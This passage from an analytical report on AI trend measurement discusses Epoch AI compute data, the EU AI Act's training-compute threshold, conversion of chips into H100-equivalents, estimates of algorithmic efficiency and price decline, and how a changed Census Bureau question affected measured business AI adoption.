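People who download the data need to check which rows they are using. According to Epoch AI's changelog, the database's documentation covered only notable models until July 2025 and now covers every machine-learning model that Epoch records. A trend line through all the rows would describe a different set of models from one through the notable models only. Epoch also clarified its criterion for frontier models in May 2025.

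### A fixed threshold and a moving definition

For years, nearly all the compute in a language model's training went into *pretraining*, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a large collection of text. Developers now use more compute in other stages. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the training software rewards successful attempts. Developers also use models to generate synthetic training data. Reasoning models also use more compute after training, each time they answer a question.

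The trend across OpenAI's models depends on which compute is counted. Transformer reports that each earlier GPT model used roughly a hundred times as much pretraining compute as the one before. GPT-5 used less than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, according to Epoch. A chart of pretraining compute would therefore show a fall for OpenAI in 2025. The fall would probably be smaller on a chart of all training compute, because reinforcement learning made up more of GPT-5's total, and a chart of compute per answer might show a rise.

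Such changes in definition have legal consequences in the European Union. Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Its developer has extra duties, such as testing the model for dangerous abilities and reporting serious incidents. According to the Act's introductory recitals, the total includes pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning.

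A hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters, all used for every token, shows how much the definition matters. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on that token takes another six.

| Stage | Tokens | Operations per parameter and token | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 14 trillion | 6 | 8.4 × 10^24 |
| Writing synthetic data | 5 trillion | 2 | 1.0 × 10^24 |
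| Reinforcement learning | 2 trillion | 8 | 1.6 × 10^24 |
| Total | | | 1.1 × 10^25 |

The model's pretraining compute is below the threshold, but its total training compute is above it. Running the model for customers would not count toward the threshold, although generating 50 trillion tokens of answers would take another 10^25 FLOP. Two developers could also use the same total compute, one on a bigger pretraining run and the other on longer reasoning for each answer, and only the first might cross the threshold.

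Outsiders often can't tell whether a model is above or below the 10^25 threshold. GPT-4 is fairly clearly above it, because its chips would have had to run at less than 16% utilization for it to stay below. But if a model's test scores suggest 8 × 10^24, the threefold error described above means the true figure could be anywhere from 2.5 × 10^24 to 2.6 × 10^25.

Even if everyone agrees on what to count, the threshold means something different each year. It was half of GPT-4's compute in March 2023 but 2% of Grok 4's in July 2025. A developer with a fiftieth of the leader's compute was therefore far below the line in 2023 and right on it in 2025. Because the number of models above 10^25 will rise even if the gap between leading and ordinary developers stays the same, it's a poor indicator of how many companies are close to the frontier. Better training methods shift the threshold's meaning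 in the other direction, since new models just under the line are more capable each year.

A fixed threshold can still be reasonable. If a given amount of compute brings a given level of danger, the number of models above the threshold should rise as compute gets cheaper. If the threshold rose with the frontier, the rules would stop covering today's largest models within a few years, even though those models would be no safer. But the European Commission can change the threshold, and if it does, counts of models above it from before and after that date won't be directly comparable.

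### Converting chips into H100s

The other main series counts chips. Simply adding them up would be misleading, because the newest chips are many times faster than those from a few years ago. For example, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, shipments of Google's TPU chips through the manufacturer Broadcom rose by about 65% in one quarter of 2026, while the computing power shipped doubled, because Google was switching to a more powerful chip.

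Analysts therefore convert everything into H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* explains that the H100 was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. For each type of chip, Epoch divides the peak number of dense 8-bit operations per second by the H100's number, then multiplies by the chips sold. ("Dense" excludes a shortcut that skips zeros.) These conversion rates follow from the units and totals in the table that Epoch AI published in January 2026:

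| Chip | Maker | H100-equivalents per chip |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | Nvidia | 0.32 |
| H20 | Nvidia, for China | 0.15 |
| H100 and H200 | Nvidia | 1 |
| B200 and B300 | Nvidia | 2.5 |
| TPU v4 | Google | 0.14 |
| TPU v7 | Google | 2.3 |
| MI300X | AMD | 1.3 |
| Trainium2 | Amazon | 0.67 |

The conversion depends on the *number format*, the number of bits a chip uses to store each value. Most chips do twice as many operations per second at 8 bits as at 16, so their ratio to the H100 is the same in both formats, and Epoch says the choice usually doesn't matter. TPU v4 is an exception because it is no faster at 8 bits than at 16. In 16-bit operations it would count as 0.28 of an H100, twice its rate in the table. The choice could matter more as developers move to 4 bits, since Nvidia's Blackwell chips (the B200 and B300) have a 4-bit mode and the H100 doesn't.

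Memory makes a bigger difference. To generate each token, a chip has to read the model's parameters and its stored record of the conversation from memory, so memory speed often limits the output. The H200 has the same processor speed as the H100 but faster memory, and 141 gigabytes of it instead of 80. Both count as one H100-equivalent. The H20, which Nvidia slowed down to comply with American export rules, counts as less than a sixth of an H100, although its memory is faster than the H100's. An estimate of Chinese computing power in H100-equivalents may therefore be reasonable for training but much too low for running models.

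Epoch addressed this in November 2026 with a second unit, the Inference Performance Index, which measures how well chips run trained models (*inference*). It compares hardware by memory and communication between chips as well as by processor speed (Li 2026, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*). According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, the index estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when each request has 262,000 tokens already in memory and about 1,000 new ones to process, as when an AI agent takes another step in a long task. One GB300, a version of the B300 that Nvidia sells in linked racks, is worth eight H200s on this index, compared with two and a half H200s when both chips are measured in H100-equivalents.

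A different workload would give a different rate. Epoch AI's separate analysis of whether the world is running short of compute modeled requests with 8,000, 25,000 and 128,000 tokens of input. The shorter ones put much less strain on memory. Results also vary with the model. NVIDIA says that, per megawatt of electricity, GB300 systems process up to 15 times as much as H200 systems with DeepSeek V4 Pro and up to 80 times as much with Kimi K3. These are a vendor's best cases, but memory could explain the gap between them. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1,400 gigabytes even at 4 bits each, while the eight H200s in one server have only 1,128 gigabytes between them.

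### How estimates of chip sales change

Epoch estimates chip sales from companies' financial reports, their public statements, and reports by analysts and journalists. Most of its 90% intervals span a factor of about two. It is most confident in its Nvidia estimates, which direct disclosures support, and least confident in those for Amazon's Trainium. As with METR's time horizons, a constant proportional error would not affect the growth rate.

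Nvidia's fiscal quarters end about a month after calendar quarters, so Epoch assumes a constant rate of sales within each fiscal quarter and splits the sales between calendar quarters. The latest calendar quarter is incomplete until the next financial report. In the January 2026 table, sales fall from 3.9 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2025 to 1.5 million in the fourth because Epoch had Nvidia's sales only up to 26 October. Epoch marked the fourth quarter as incomplete.

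Later figures fill such gaps. The January table lists 1.6 million B200s and 0.94 million B300s sold to date. Epoch's later analysis of the compute shortage lists 1.9 million and 1.5 million as of the same quarter. If sales had continued at October's rate to the end of the year, the January numbers would have grown to 1.85 million and 1.39 million, so the missing weeks account for nearly all of the B200 revision and most of the B300 revision.

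The growth rate has also been revised. In an early Epoch AI series that counted only Nvidia's chips, total computing power had grown 2.3 times a year since 2019. In January 2026, with five makers in the data, Epoch AI reported growth of 3.3 times a year since 2022, with an interval of 2.7 to 4.1. In October, Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You reported 2.5 times a year since 2024 in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. Epoch fitted both the January and October trends to quarterly sales, although the January page described its figure as growth in total capacity.

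It is possible to see what drives these differences by fitting a trend to the January table in several ways:

| Quarters and makers in the fit | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| All quarters, including the incomplete first and last | 3.4× |
| Complete quarters since 2022 | 3.9× |
| Complete quarters since 2022, Nvidia and Google only | 3.6× |
| Complete quarters since 2024 | 2.7× |

The start date matters most. Sales grew almost sixfold between the last quarter of 2022 and the last quarter of 2023, when Nvidia's H100 arrived and ChatGPT had set off a rush to buy it. Starting the trend in 2024 instead of 2022 excludes that surge. On the January data alone, this change lowers growth to 2.7, so only the further drop to 2.5 depends on new information.

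Leaving out incomplete quarters raises the rate from 3.4 to 3.9. Epoch's published rate of 3.3 is much closer to 3.4, so the unfinished last quarter may have lowered it.

The third row of the table shows a composition effect. Epoch's data for Amazon, AMD and Huawei begin in 2024, so their earlier sales are missing. Epoch argues that this hardly affects growth, because these makers accounted for less than 10% of chip production at the start of 2024. That is their share of all the computing power sold up to then, but the trend measures sales per quarter, and they made up 25% of sales in that quarter. Total sales appear to rise by 73% from the last quarter of 2023 to the first of 2024, compared with 30% for Nvidia and Google alone. Over the whole period, including the other three makers raises the growth rate modestly, from 3.6 to 3.9. The true rate is probably in between, because those makers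 sold some chips before 2024.

Growth may have slowed further since 2024. Epoch AI finds some evidence of this, but the slowdown isn't statistically significant and may be a lull between generations of chips. Nvidia had started shipping its next generation, Rubin, but had not yet recorded revenue from it in the fiscal quarter that ended in July.

### 2.5-fold and 4.6-fold growth

Three weeks after the October finding, Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reported much faster growth from the same sales data. The October finding counts chips sold per quarter (a flow) and measures 8-bit operations. Li's counts all chips sold to date (a stock) and uses the new index to measure the capacity to run AI agents.

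Epoch's other figures fill in the missing combinations:

| | 8-bit operations | Capacity to run agents |
|---|---|---|
| Chips sold per quarter | 2.5× a year | 3.3× |
| All chips sold to date | 2.6× | 4.6× |

The 2.5 is a trend since 2024, while the other three compare the second quarter of 2026 with the second quarter of 2025.

A flow and a stock can grow at the same rate. If sales have always grown 2.5-fold a year, total sales to date also grow 2.5-fold a year, because every past year's sales are 2.5 times those of the year before. The left-hand column is close to this case, so switching from flow to stock there multiplies growth by only 1.04. Changing the unit afterwards multiplies it by 1.77, so the unit seems to explain nearly all of the difference. Changing the unit first multiplies growth by 1.32, and switching to a stock then multiplies it by 1.39. As with the invented survey of businesses,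 how much each change seems to explain depends on which is made first.

This is because the total stock of chips was older than the chips being sold. In the January table, Blackwell chips provided 54% of the 8-bit computing power sold in the second quarter of 2025 but only 27% of all the power sold up to then. A comparison of quarterly sales therefore starts when most of the power sold was already Blackwell, while a comparison of stocks starts with many Hopper chips (the H100 and its relatives). Hopper chips are weak at running agents, so the new chips make a bigger difference to the stock.

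The size of that difference follows from the bottom row. The stock's 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold, a gain of 1.6 times its starting size, while its capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold, a gain of 3.6 times its starting size. Dividing 3.6 by 1.6 gives 2.25, so each unit of 8-bit computing power sold during the year added 2.25 times as much capacity to run agents as an average unit in the old stock provided. By mid-2026, Blackwell chips made up 50% of the stock in 8-bit operations and about 73% in capacity to run agents, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*.

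Both stocks are totals of everything sold. Epoch doesn't subtract retired chips or wait until buyers have installed new ones. With sales growing this fast, old chips are a small part of the total, so retirements probably matter little. Allowing for any delay between sale and use would lower the level in both years but might barely change the growth rate.

The growth estimate of 4.6 has an interval of 4.2 to 5.1, which covers uncertainty about how many chips companies sold and which ones. The interval doesn't cover error in the index, which estimates what the hardware could do without accounting for how mature the software is. When Epoch checked the index against the Kimi K3 model, a GB300 delivered about half of the predicted output. The growth rate is unaffected if older chips fall short by the same proportion, but 4.6 is too high if they come closer to their predicted output because engineers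 have had years to tune software for them.

The growth rate of 4.6 times a year is the better guide to how many agents the world's chips could run, because counting 8-bit operations leaves out the memory that long tasks depend on. It is a poor guide to the growth of training compute, and it shouldn't be projected far ahead. Replacing an H200 with a GB300 multiplied capacity by eight, but in Epoch's model, replacing a GB300 with Nvidia's VR200 multiplies it by only about 2.2. Quarterly additions of agent capacity are already growing more slowly than the stock, at 3.3 times a year, and if they continue at that pace, the stock's growth will fall towards the same rate.

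## Algorithmic efficiency and price: the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance

The same amount of computing power produces a better model each year because developers find ways to train models with fewer operations. Analysts measure this by fixing a level of performance and tracking how fast the minimum computing power or money needed to reach it falls. Published rates for training compute range from less than twofold to about 60-fold a year. For the price of using a model, two estimates from autumn 2026 are 1.7-fold and 13-fold a year.

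### Two levels, two rates

*Algorithmic efficiency* in this sense is the amount of training compute needed to reach a given score, and algorithmic progress is the fall in that amount. If the lowest compute that reaches the score drops from c₀ to c₁ over T years, then

yearly reduction factor = (c₀ / c₁)^(1/T)

With more than two data points, analysts usually fit a straight line to the logarithm of the lowest cost.

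Counting operations instead of dollars leaves out the effect of faster and cheaper chips, which can be large. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) gives an example from image recognition. The operations needed to reach one accuracy target had fallen 10-fold, while entrants in a public contest cut the dollar cost of reaching it 184-fold, from $2,323 to $12.60, in under a year. Fixing the score avoids having to decide how much a one-point gain is worth, but it doesn't hold everything else constant. A newer model may have better training data, use more compute on each answer, or learn from the output of a larger model whose training cost is left out of the total.

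The choice of score can matter a great deal, as these four invented models show:

| Model | Released | Score | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | January 2023 | 62% | 100 |
| B | January 2024 | 82% | 400 |
| C | January 2025 | 63% | 25 |
| D | January 2025 | 81% | 40 |

The lowest compute needed to reach 60% falls from 100 (model A) to 25 (model C) in two years, or twofold a year. For 80%, it falls from 400 (model B) to 40 (model D) in one year, or tenfold.

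If the level is 63%, model A misses it by one point. Model B is then the first to reach it, using 400 units of compute, and C needs 25 a year later, which is a 16-fold fall. Raising the level from 62% to 63% therefore changes the rate from 2 to 16. This happens because B scored well above 63%. Nobody trained a smaller version of B, which could probably have reached 63% with far less than 400 units.

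### Image recognition: 16 months or nine?

Hernandez and Brown used the accuracy of AlexNet, the 2012 neural network that started the current wave of interest in neural networks, as their fixed level of performance. On ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, their copy of AlexNet had the right label among its top five guesses 79.1% of the time. They retrained later designs, mostly from public code, and counted the operations each one needed to match that accuracy. EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, needed 1/22 as many passes through the photographs and half as many operations per pass. It therefore used 44 times less compute than AlexNet, which means the compute needed to reach that accuracy halved about every 16 months.

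Hernandez and Brown also reported that the 44-fold gain is sensitive to training choices. AlexNet reached 78.8% accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data, and if its developers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold. For the newer designs, lowering the learning rate (the size of each adjustment in training) gradually instead of in steps often raised measured efficiency two- to fourfold but hardly affected their final accuracy.

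Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, tried to avoid choosing a level. They fitted one equation to published results, in which accuracy depends on training compute, the amount of data and the year. One coefficient gives the benefit of more compute and another the benefit of a later date, so

halving time = ln 2 × (benefit per unit of log compute) / (benefit per year)

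The coefficients, 0.154 and 0.159, give a halving time of about eight months, and the average over resampled data was nine months. The 95% interval ran from 3.6 to 25 months, which corresponds to a tenfold yearly reduction at the fast end and a 1.4-fold one at the slow end.

Erdil and Besiroglu suggest that Hernandez and Brown found slower progress partly because AlexNet's level is so low. They show how much the level can matter by estimating a separate halving time for each of several accuracies, counting only a model's first guess:

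| Accuracy | Halving time | Yearly reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 7.7 months | 2.9× |
| 70% | 7.5 months | 3.0× |
| 80% | 6.7 months | 3.5× |
| 84% | 5.4 months | 4.7× |
| 88% | 0.67 months | about 250,000× |

No technology sustains a 250,000-fold annual fall in price. The figure presumably rests on a few models released close together, because 88% accuracy was close to the best anyone had achieved.

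But the table doesn't support their explanation of the gap. AlexNet's first guess was right about 63% of the time, and at that level their own data give a halving time of just under eight months, not 16. Most of the gap must have another cause. It may be that Erdil and Besiroglu left out retrained copies of old models and sometimes estimated compute from training time, assuming that chips ran at 30% of their peak speed. Better software shortens training, so estimates made this way would wrongly show a saving in operations. Hernandez and Brown counted operations directly, so faster software didn't affect their results.

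### Language models: from threefold to 60-fold

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) applied a similar approach to text. It estimated the rate of decline in the pretraining compute needed to reach a fixed error in predicting text. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the data covered 231 models from 2012 to 2023, and the required compute halved every 8.4 months, with an interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a 2.7-fold reduction a year, usually rounded to three.

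Ho and colleagues returned to the question in 2025 with the capability scale behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They assumed that

capability = k × log(training compute) + b

where k is the benefit of more compute and b stands for the quality of the algorithms. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of exp(Δb/k). To estimate k, they needed models of different sizes trained in the same way, and had only twelve, from three generations of Meta's Llama. On average k was 0.168 and Δb was 0.297, which gives a factor of about 6.

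The estimated yearly reduction is fivefold using the first Llama generation, fourfold using Llama 2 and 20-fold using Llama 3.1. The Llama 3.1 estimate is the highest because capability rose least with size among those models, so compute explains less of the overall progress and algorithms must explain more. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of this result but saw no strong reason to exclude it, so their full range is 1- to 50-fold. Their central estimate rose to ninefold when they followed the models with the best algorithms for their time instead of the most capable models.

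The highest estimate in common use is about 60-fold a year. It measures *catch-up*, the speed at which later developers match an earlier frontier model with less compute. The estimate is based on the scores of models released from March 2023 to September 2025 on a general index from Artificial Analysis. At every fifth point on the index, the analyst drew a line through the models that had each reached that level with less compute than any earlier model. Yearly reductions in compute ranged from twofold at one level to 30,000-fold at another. Averaging their logarithms with subjective weights gives 57-fold, while the median is 16-fold.

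The level with the 30,000-fold rate resembles model B in the example. The first model to reach it was Grok 3, which xAI trained with an enormous amount of compute. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with much less, but algorithms did not improve that much in a week. Leaving out Grok 3 and another very large model, Llama 3.1-405B, lowers the weighted average to 44 but hardly changes the median, so outliers explain only part of the high estimate. The analyst's own overall estimate was 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

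| Estimate | Level held fixed | Yearly reduction in compute | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet | 1.7× | not given |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Accuracy on ImageNet | 2.5× | 1.4–10 |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Error in predicting text | 2.7× | 1.8–6.3 |
| Ho and colleagues, most capable models | Capability estimated from many benchmarks | 6× | 1–50 |
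| Ho and colleagues, best algorithms | Capability estimated from many benchmarks | 9× | 3–40 |
| Catch-up, 2023–2025 | Artificial Analysis index | 16× (median) or 57× (weighted average) | 2–30,000 across levels |

### How much of this is disagreement?

The choice of performance level can produce a wider spread than the gap between these headline figures, as the ImageNet table and the catch-up analysis show. Much of the remaining difference comes from definitions. Text-prediction error mostly reflects pretraining, so the 2.7-fold estimate leaves out most of what developers have since gained from later stages of training. The catch-up estimate includes those gains. It also includes *distilled* models, which learn from a stronger model's output, while Ho and colleagues excluded models known to be distilled. Finally, it counts reasoning models at their highest effort, which makes them appear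 to need less training compute for their performance because they use more compute when they answer.

Catch-up rates also reflect differences in efficiency between companies. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) estimates that the compute needed to reach the same capability differs by a factor of up to 61 between developers. If an inefficient developer reaches a level first and an efficient one follows, the least compute needed to reach that level drops steeply, even if neither has changed its methods. This composition effect matters to anyone asking how soon others will be able to afford a given capability, but it shouldn't be projected forward as if it were a yearly improvement in methods.

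Scale is another reason why estimates differ. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that two changes could account for most of the measured progress between 2017 and 2023. One was the move from LSTMs, an older type of network, to transformers. The other was a better balance between a model's size and the amount of text it learns from. Both help more as training runs get larger. As a hypothetical example, suppose a new design's advantage doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. If training compute grows 4.1-fold a year, measured efficiency then rises 1.5-fold a year even if nothing new is invented.

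When the advantage of new methods depends on scale, the measured progress depends on whether the old or the new model is the baseline. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* contrasts the extra compute that 2020 methods would need to match a 2024 model with the compute that 2024 methods would save in matching a 2020 model. These figures can differ, though people often treat them as the same. If the new methods are twice as efficient at the old model's size and 30 times as efficient at the new model's size, the old methods would need 30 times as much compute to match the new model, but the new methods would only halve the compute needed to match the old one.

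Estimates of algorithmic progress at the frontier still disagree. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* finds that improvements shared across the industry raised efficiency only 7.5-fold over a period in which frontier compute grew nearly 5,000-fold. That is about 3 doublings from shared algorithms and 12 from compute. At Ho and colleagues' rate of sixfold a year, a 7.5-fold gain would take just over a year, whereas frontier compute takes several years to grow 5,000-fold. The conflict is again partly about definitions, because the 7.5-fold figure excludes improvements that individual companies kept to themselves. The rest is a dispute about how much of recent progress would have happened with old methods and bigger budgets. Training old designs at today's largest sizes would do much to settle it, but would be very expensive.

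### The price of using a model

The same method works for the price of using a trained model. Emberson and Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, a report for Epoch AI, found that the price of reaching a given level of performance had fallen about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. They used five benchmarks, which Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* lists as GPQA Diamond, Tiers 1–3 of FrontierMath, a mock version of the American mathematics exam AIME, and two sets of chess and game puzzles. At each date they took the cheapest model that reached a given score. They also counted the tokens each model used, because a model with a low price per token can still be expensive if it reasons at length.

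*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a summary of the report, begins its evidence with OpenAI's o3, which could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for about 30 cents a question. (The 75% is corrected for guessing. On a test with four options per question, it means 81.25% correct answers.) Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for 0.04 cents a question, a 725-fold fall. This is more than 80-fold a year, about six times the headline factor, so the example is far from typical.

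The rate varies with the benchmark and even more with how long ago a model first reached the level:

| | Fall per quarter | Yearly reduction |
|---|---|---|
| All benchmarks | 47% | 13× |
| Games | 39–43% | 7–10× |
| Mathematics | 50–52% | 16–19× |
| A level that a model has just reached | 66% | 75× |
| The same level two years later | 32% | 4.7× |

Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new capability, until competitors catch up. The report didn't test this, and Pplware notes that prices fell fastest at the start on only three of the five benchmarks.

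Earlier estimates vary as widely. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of reaching a given level of benchmark performance fell 5- to 10-fold a year. It also cites work that measured the expected cost of getting a correct answer on two mathematics tests. That cost fell 24.5-fold a year on MATH 500 and 3.2-fold a year on AIME 2024.

All these figures apply to a buyer who switches to the cheapest adequate model as soon as it appears. Real customers don't switch that quickly, so they save less. Developers may also train models specifically for the tests, in which case a cheap model can match an expensive one's score without being as useful.

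### A price index for the whole market

Statistical agencies instead track the prices of products on sale. The simplest way is a *matched-model* index, which compares each product's price with its own price a month earlier. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) built one for language models from archived price lists and found that prices fell only 7% a year between January 2025 and July 2026. Companies rarely cut the price of an existing model. They release a better one at a similar price, and the index misses that improvement because it excludes each new model until its second month.

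Zhu's main index is *hedonic*, meaning that it adjusts prices for quality. It comes from the regression

log(price) = constant + β × capability + month effect

where β is how much more buyers pay for a more capable model, and the month effects trace the price of a constant capability. Zhu estimated capability from 4,605 benchmark scores, using an equation much like the one behind the Epoch index. The average list price actually rose by 0.07 a year in logarithms. But the models on sale became so much more capable that, valued at β, the improvement was worth a fall of 0.58. The difference, 0.51, is a fall of about 40% a year, with an interval from 10% to 59%.

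Capability is an estimate, and the index depends on how the analyst handles its error. Zhu's planned method draws 20 plausible capability values for every model and averages the results. Because the draws ignore prices, they weaken the measured relationship between capability and price, which makes β too small and the estimated fall in prices too slow. Another option is to treat the best estimates as exact. *Regression calibration* is a compromise that pulls the least certain estimates towards the average for models that entered the market in the same month.

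Zhu also checked the ten benchmarks that link older models to newer ones, the anchors of the scale. Of the nine that could be tested, six behaved differently for models released in different years, a possible sign of contamination. Zhu recomputed the index without them:

| Treatment of error | Yearly fall, all ten anchors | Yearly fall, without the six |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible values (planned) | 40% | 29% |
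| Regression calibration | 53% | 30% |
| Best estimates taken as exact | 59% | 32% |

Dropping the six benchmarks hardly changed the ranking of the models (the rank correlation was 0.998), but it changed the distances between them and halved β when the best estimates were taken as exact. An analyst who compared only the rankings would have missed the problem. Without the six benchmarks, the interval for two of the three treatments includes the possibility of no fall.

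Saturated benchmarks caused less trouble than Zhu expected. A benchmark could serve as an anchor only if recent models' scores on it still differed enough. Estimates were most precise for the strongest models, because companies and leaderboards test those on the most benchmarks.

The price series also had a break in August 2026. Zhu's first version included that month and reported a fall of 52% a year (0.73 in logarithms). The data for every earlier month came from archived pages, but the August data came from live pages, which listed largely different offers. Of the 295 offers in the July data, 286 were missing in August. For the 203 models with a price in both months, the median change was zero. The current version ends in July.

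Zhu's 40% annual reduction (1.7-fold) is still far smaller than Epoch's 13-fold, even when only the cheapest adequate model is followed. In Zhu's data, the lowest price per token fell 1.6-fold a year among models above the median capability of January 2025, and 2.3-fold among those in the top quarter. The periods differ, since Epoch's data begin in 2023. Epoch also counts the tokens needed to finish a question, and newer models may need fewer for the same score. Zhu tried to build an index per completed task but had only one measurement of token use, from summer 2026, and data on just 14 of the 87 models that set Epoch's record-low costs. It was therefore unclear whether the index had risen or fallen.

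### Can a rate be carried over?

Forecasters often put one of these rates into a model as a fixed parameter. Epoch AI's *Direct approach interactive model* takes its baseline from Erdil and Besiroglu's work on images, 0.4 orders of magnitude a year (2.5-fold), with an 80% interval of 0.244 to 0.775. Over five years, the central rate gives a 100-fold gain, and the interval runs from 17-fold to 7,500-fold. Because the rate comes from work on images, the model multiplies it by a factor from an internal poll to adjust for the different domain. It also caps total progress.

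Applying the rate for images to language worked well in this case, since the later estimate for language models, 2.7-fold, is almost the same. This is a weak test, though, because both estimates have wide intervals and the two studies used similar methods.

The rate at which prices fall at one level of performance is a poor guide to the rate at another. If a forecaster sees the price of a newly reached level falling 75-fold a year and projects that rate for two years, the predicted fall is 5,600-fold. If the rate instead slows steadily to 4.7-fold a year over those two years, in line with Epoch's averages, the total fall is about 350-fold.

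Applying a rate from one period to a later one is also risky. Zhu's index fell by 0.81 in natural logarithms, or about 56%, over the last eleven months of 2025. At that pace, prices would have fallen another 40% in the first seven months of 2026, but the index rose by 5%, with an interval from a 17% fall to a 32% rise. A slow, constant decline would still fit both periods, since the 2025 figure is very uncertain. Half of the net fall over the whole period came in two months, when cheap and capable models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data, so the measured rate depends heavily on which releases the period includes.

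Over a longer period, Erdil and Besiroglu attributed 71% of the improvement from AlexNet to ResNeXt-101, a 2016 design, to better algorithms, but only 25% of the improvement from ResNeXt-101 to the later BiT-L. They averaged over every order in which the changes could be made, which avoids the arbitrary choice of order in the invented survey of businesses. A forecaster who extrapolated from the early years would have overestimated the contribution of algorithms and underestimated that of compute.

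More recent forecasts combine estimates or give the whole range. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* takes a weighted average of four measures of efficiency, including those for images and for pretraining. Pooling reduces random error if the studies all measure the same quantity, but these studies hold different things fixed. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, cites a range of 3- to 60-fold a year and warns that dangerous models may eventually need too little compute for anyone to monitor. For a model that now takes a large cluster, a thousandfold reduction would take just over six years at the low rate and 20 months at the high one. The catch-up rate fits that argument better, because the argument concerns how soon others can reproduce an existing capability. It would be the wrong rate for predicting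 the best model of 2028, because that model's developers will have no stronger model to learn from.

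## AI use: a changed survey question and unlike user counts

Falling prices should lead more people and businesses to use AI, but estimates of how many already do differ widely. Estimates of AI adoption in American business for the last two months of 2025 range from 18% to 78%. The lowest estimate comes from the US Census Bureau, whose figure had nearly doubled that autumn because the Bureau changed one phrase in a questionnaire. User counts from AI companies are also hard to compare, and the companies explain less about what they count.

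### Two wordings

The Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey covers about 1.2 million businesses with employees. The Bureau divides them into six panels of 200,000 and contacts one every two weeks, so it reaches each business once every 12 weeks. From September 2023 the survey asked whether the business had used artificial intelligence in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services", and gave examples such as machine learning, virtual agents and voice recognition.

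*Measuring AI Use by U.S. Businesses* (Dinlersoz, 2024) reports that the Bureau had already used that phrase in its 2019 Annual Business Survey to capture "significant" use of AI in production. Wording had affected that survey's results too. In 2018 the Bureau asked about five technologies, such as machine vision, without mentioning AI, and just under 6% of firms used at least one. In 2019 it asked about AI by name and supplied a definition, and 3.2% said yes. The 2018 answers covered 2017 and the 2019 answers covered 2016–2018, so a real fall in AI use is very unlikely to explain the difference.

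*Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2024) reports that most respondents understood the newer survey's question when the Bureau tested it in the summer of 2023. Their most common difficulty was deciding what counts as AI. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* quotes a Census document that describes a different problem, found in later interviews. Some respondents thought the question didn't apply to them because they didn't see their business as a producer of goods or services. Others answered no, then mentioned in the interview that they used AI for hiring, accounting or project management.

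The Bureau was also preparing a longer set of AI questions at the time. In its *Non-Substantive Change Request* (2025) to the White House budget office, it reported that two rounds of interviews had ended on 20 June and that the new questions would cover uses beyond production. On 17 November 2025 it started sending out this supplement and changed the main question, which now asked about AI "in any of its business functions". The old series ended and a new one began:

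| Two weeks ending | Wording | Businesses using AI |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Producing goods or services | 3.7% |
| February 2024 | Producing goods or services | 5.4% |
| September 2025 | Producing goods or services | about 10% |
| 16 November 2025 | Any business function | 17.3% |
| 19 April 2026 | Any business function | 19.8% |
| 4 October 2026 | Any business function | 24.6% |
| 1 November 2026 | Any business function, "Super Intelligence" | 25.0% |

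The figures since November 2025 come from Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, which compiles the Bureau's data. The Bureau's own summary, *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), gives a range of 17% to 20% for December 2025 to May 2026. It dates each survey by when businesses answered, two weeks later than the period they were asked about, so its 19.8% for 3 May appears in the table under 19 April.

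### How much of the jump came from the question?

The share rose by 7.3 points between September and November 2025. The last survey with the old wording covered the two weeks to 5 October, and a government shutdown delayed the next one, so about six weeks separate the two series. Use had been growing by roughly 4 points a year, which would add half a point in six weeks. The old question would therefore probably have given about 10.5% in November, and the new wording accounts for the other 6.8 points. On this estimate, the new wording yields 1.65 times as many users as the old.

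The starting value is slightly uncertain. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a note for the Federal Reserve, reports that use rose by 3.9 points, or 68%, in the year to September 2025. These figures imply a rise from 5.7% to 9.6%, which would put the effect of the wording at about 7.2 points.

The mix of businesses that answered may have changed as well. The response rate was about 16% in the first months of the AI questions. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports a rate of around 10% while the Bureau was collecting the second supplement. The Bureau adjusts its weights for non-response by size and sector, but if businesses that use AI were more willing to answer 20 minutes of questions about it, the weights wouldn't correct for that.

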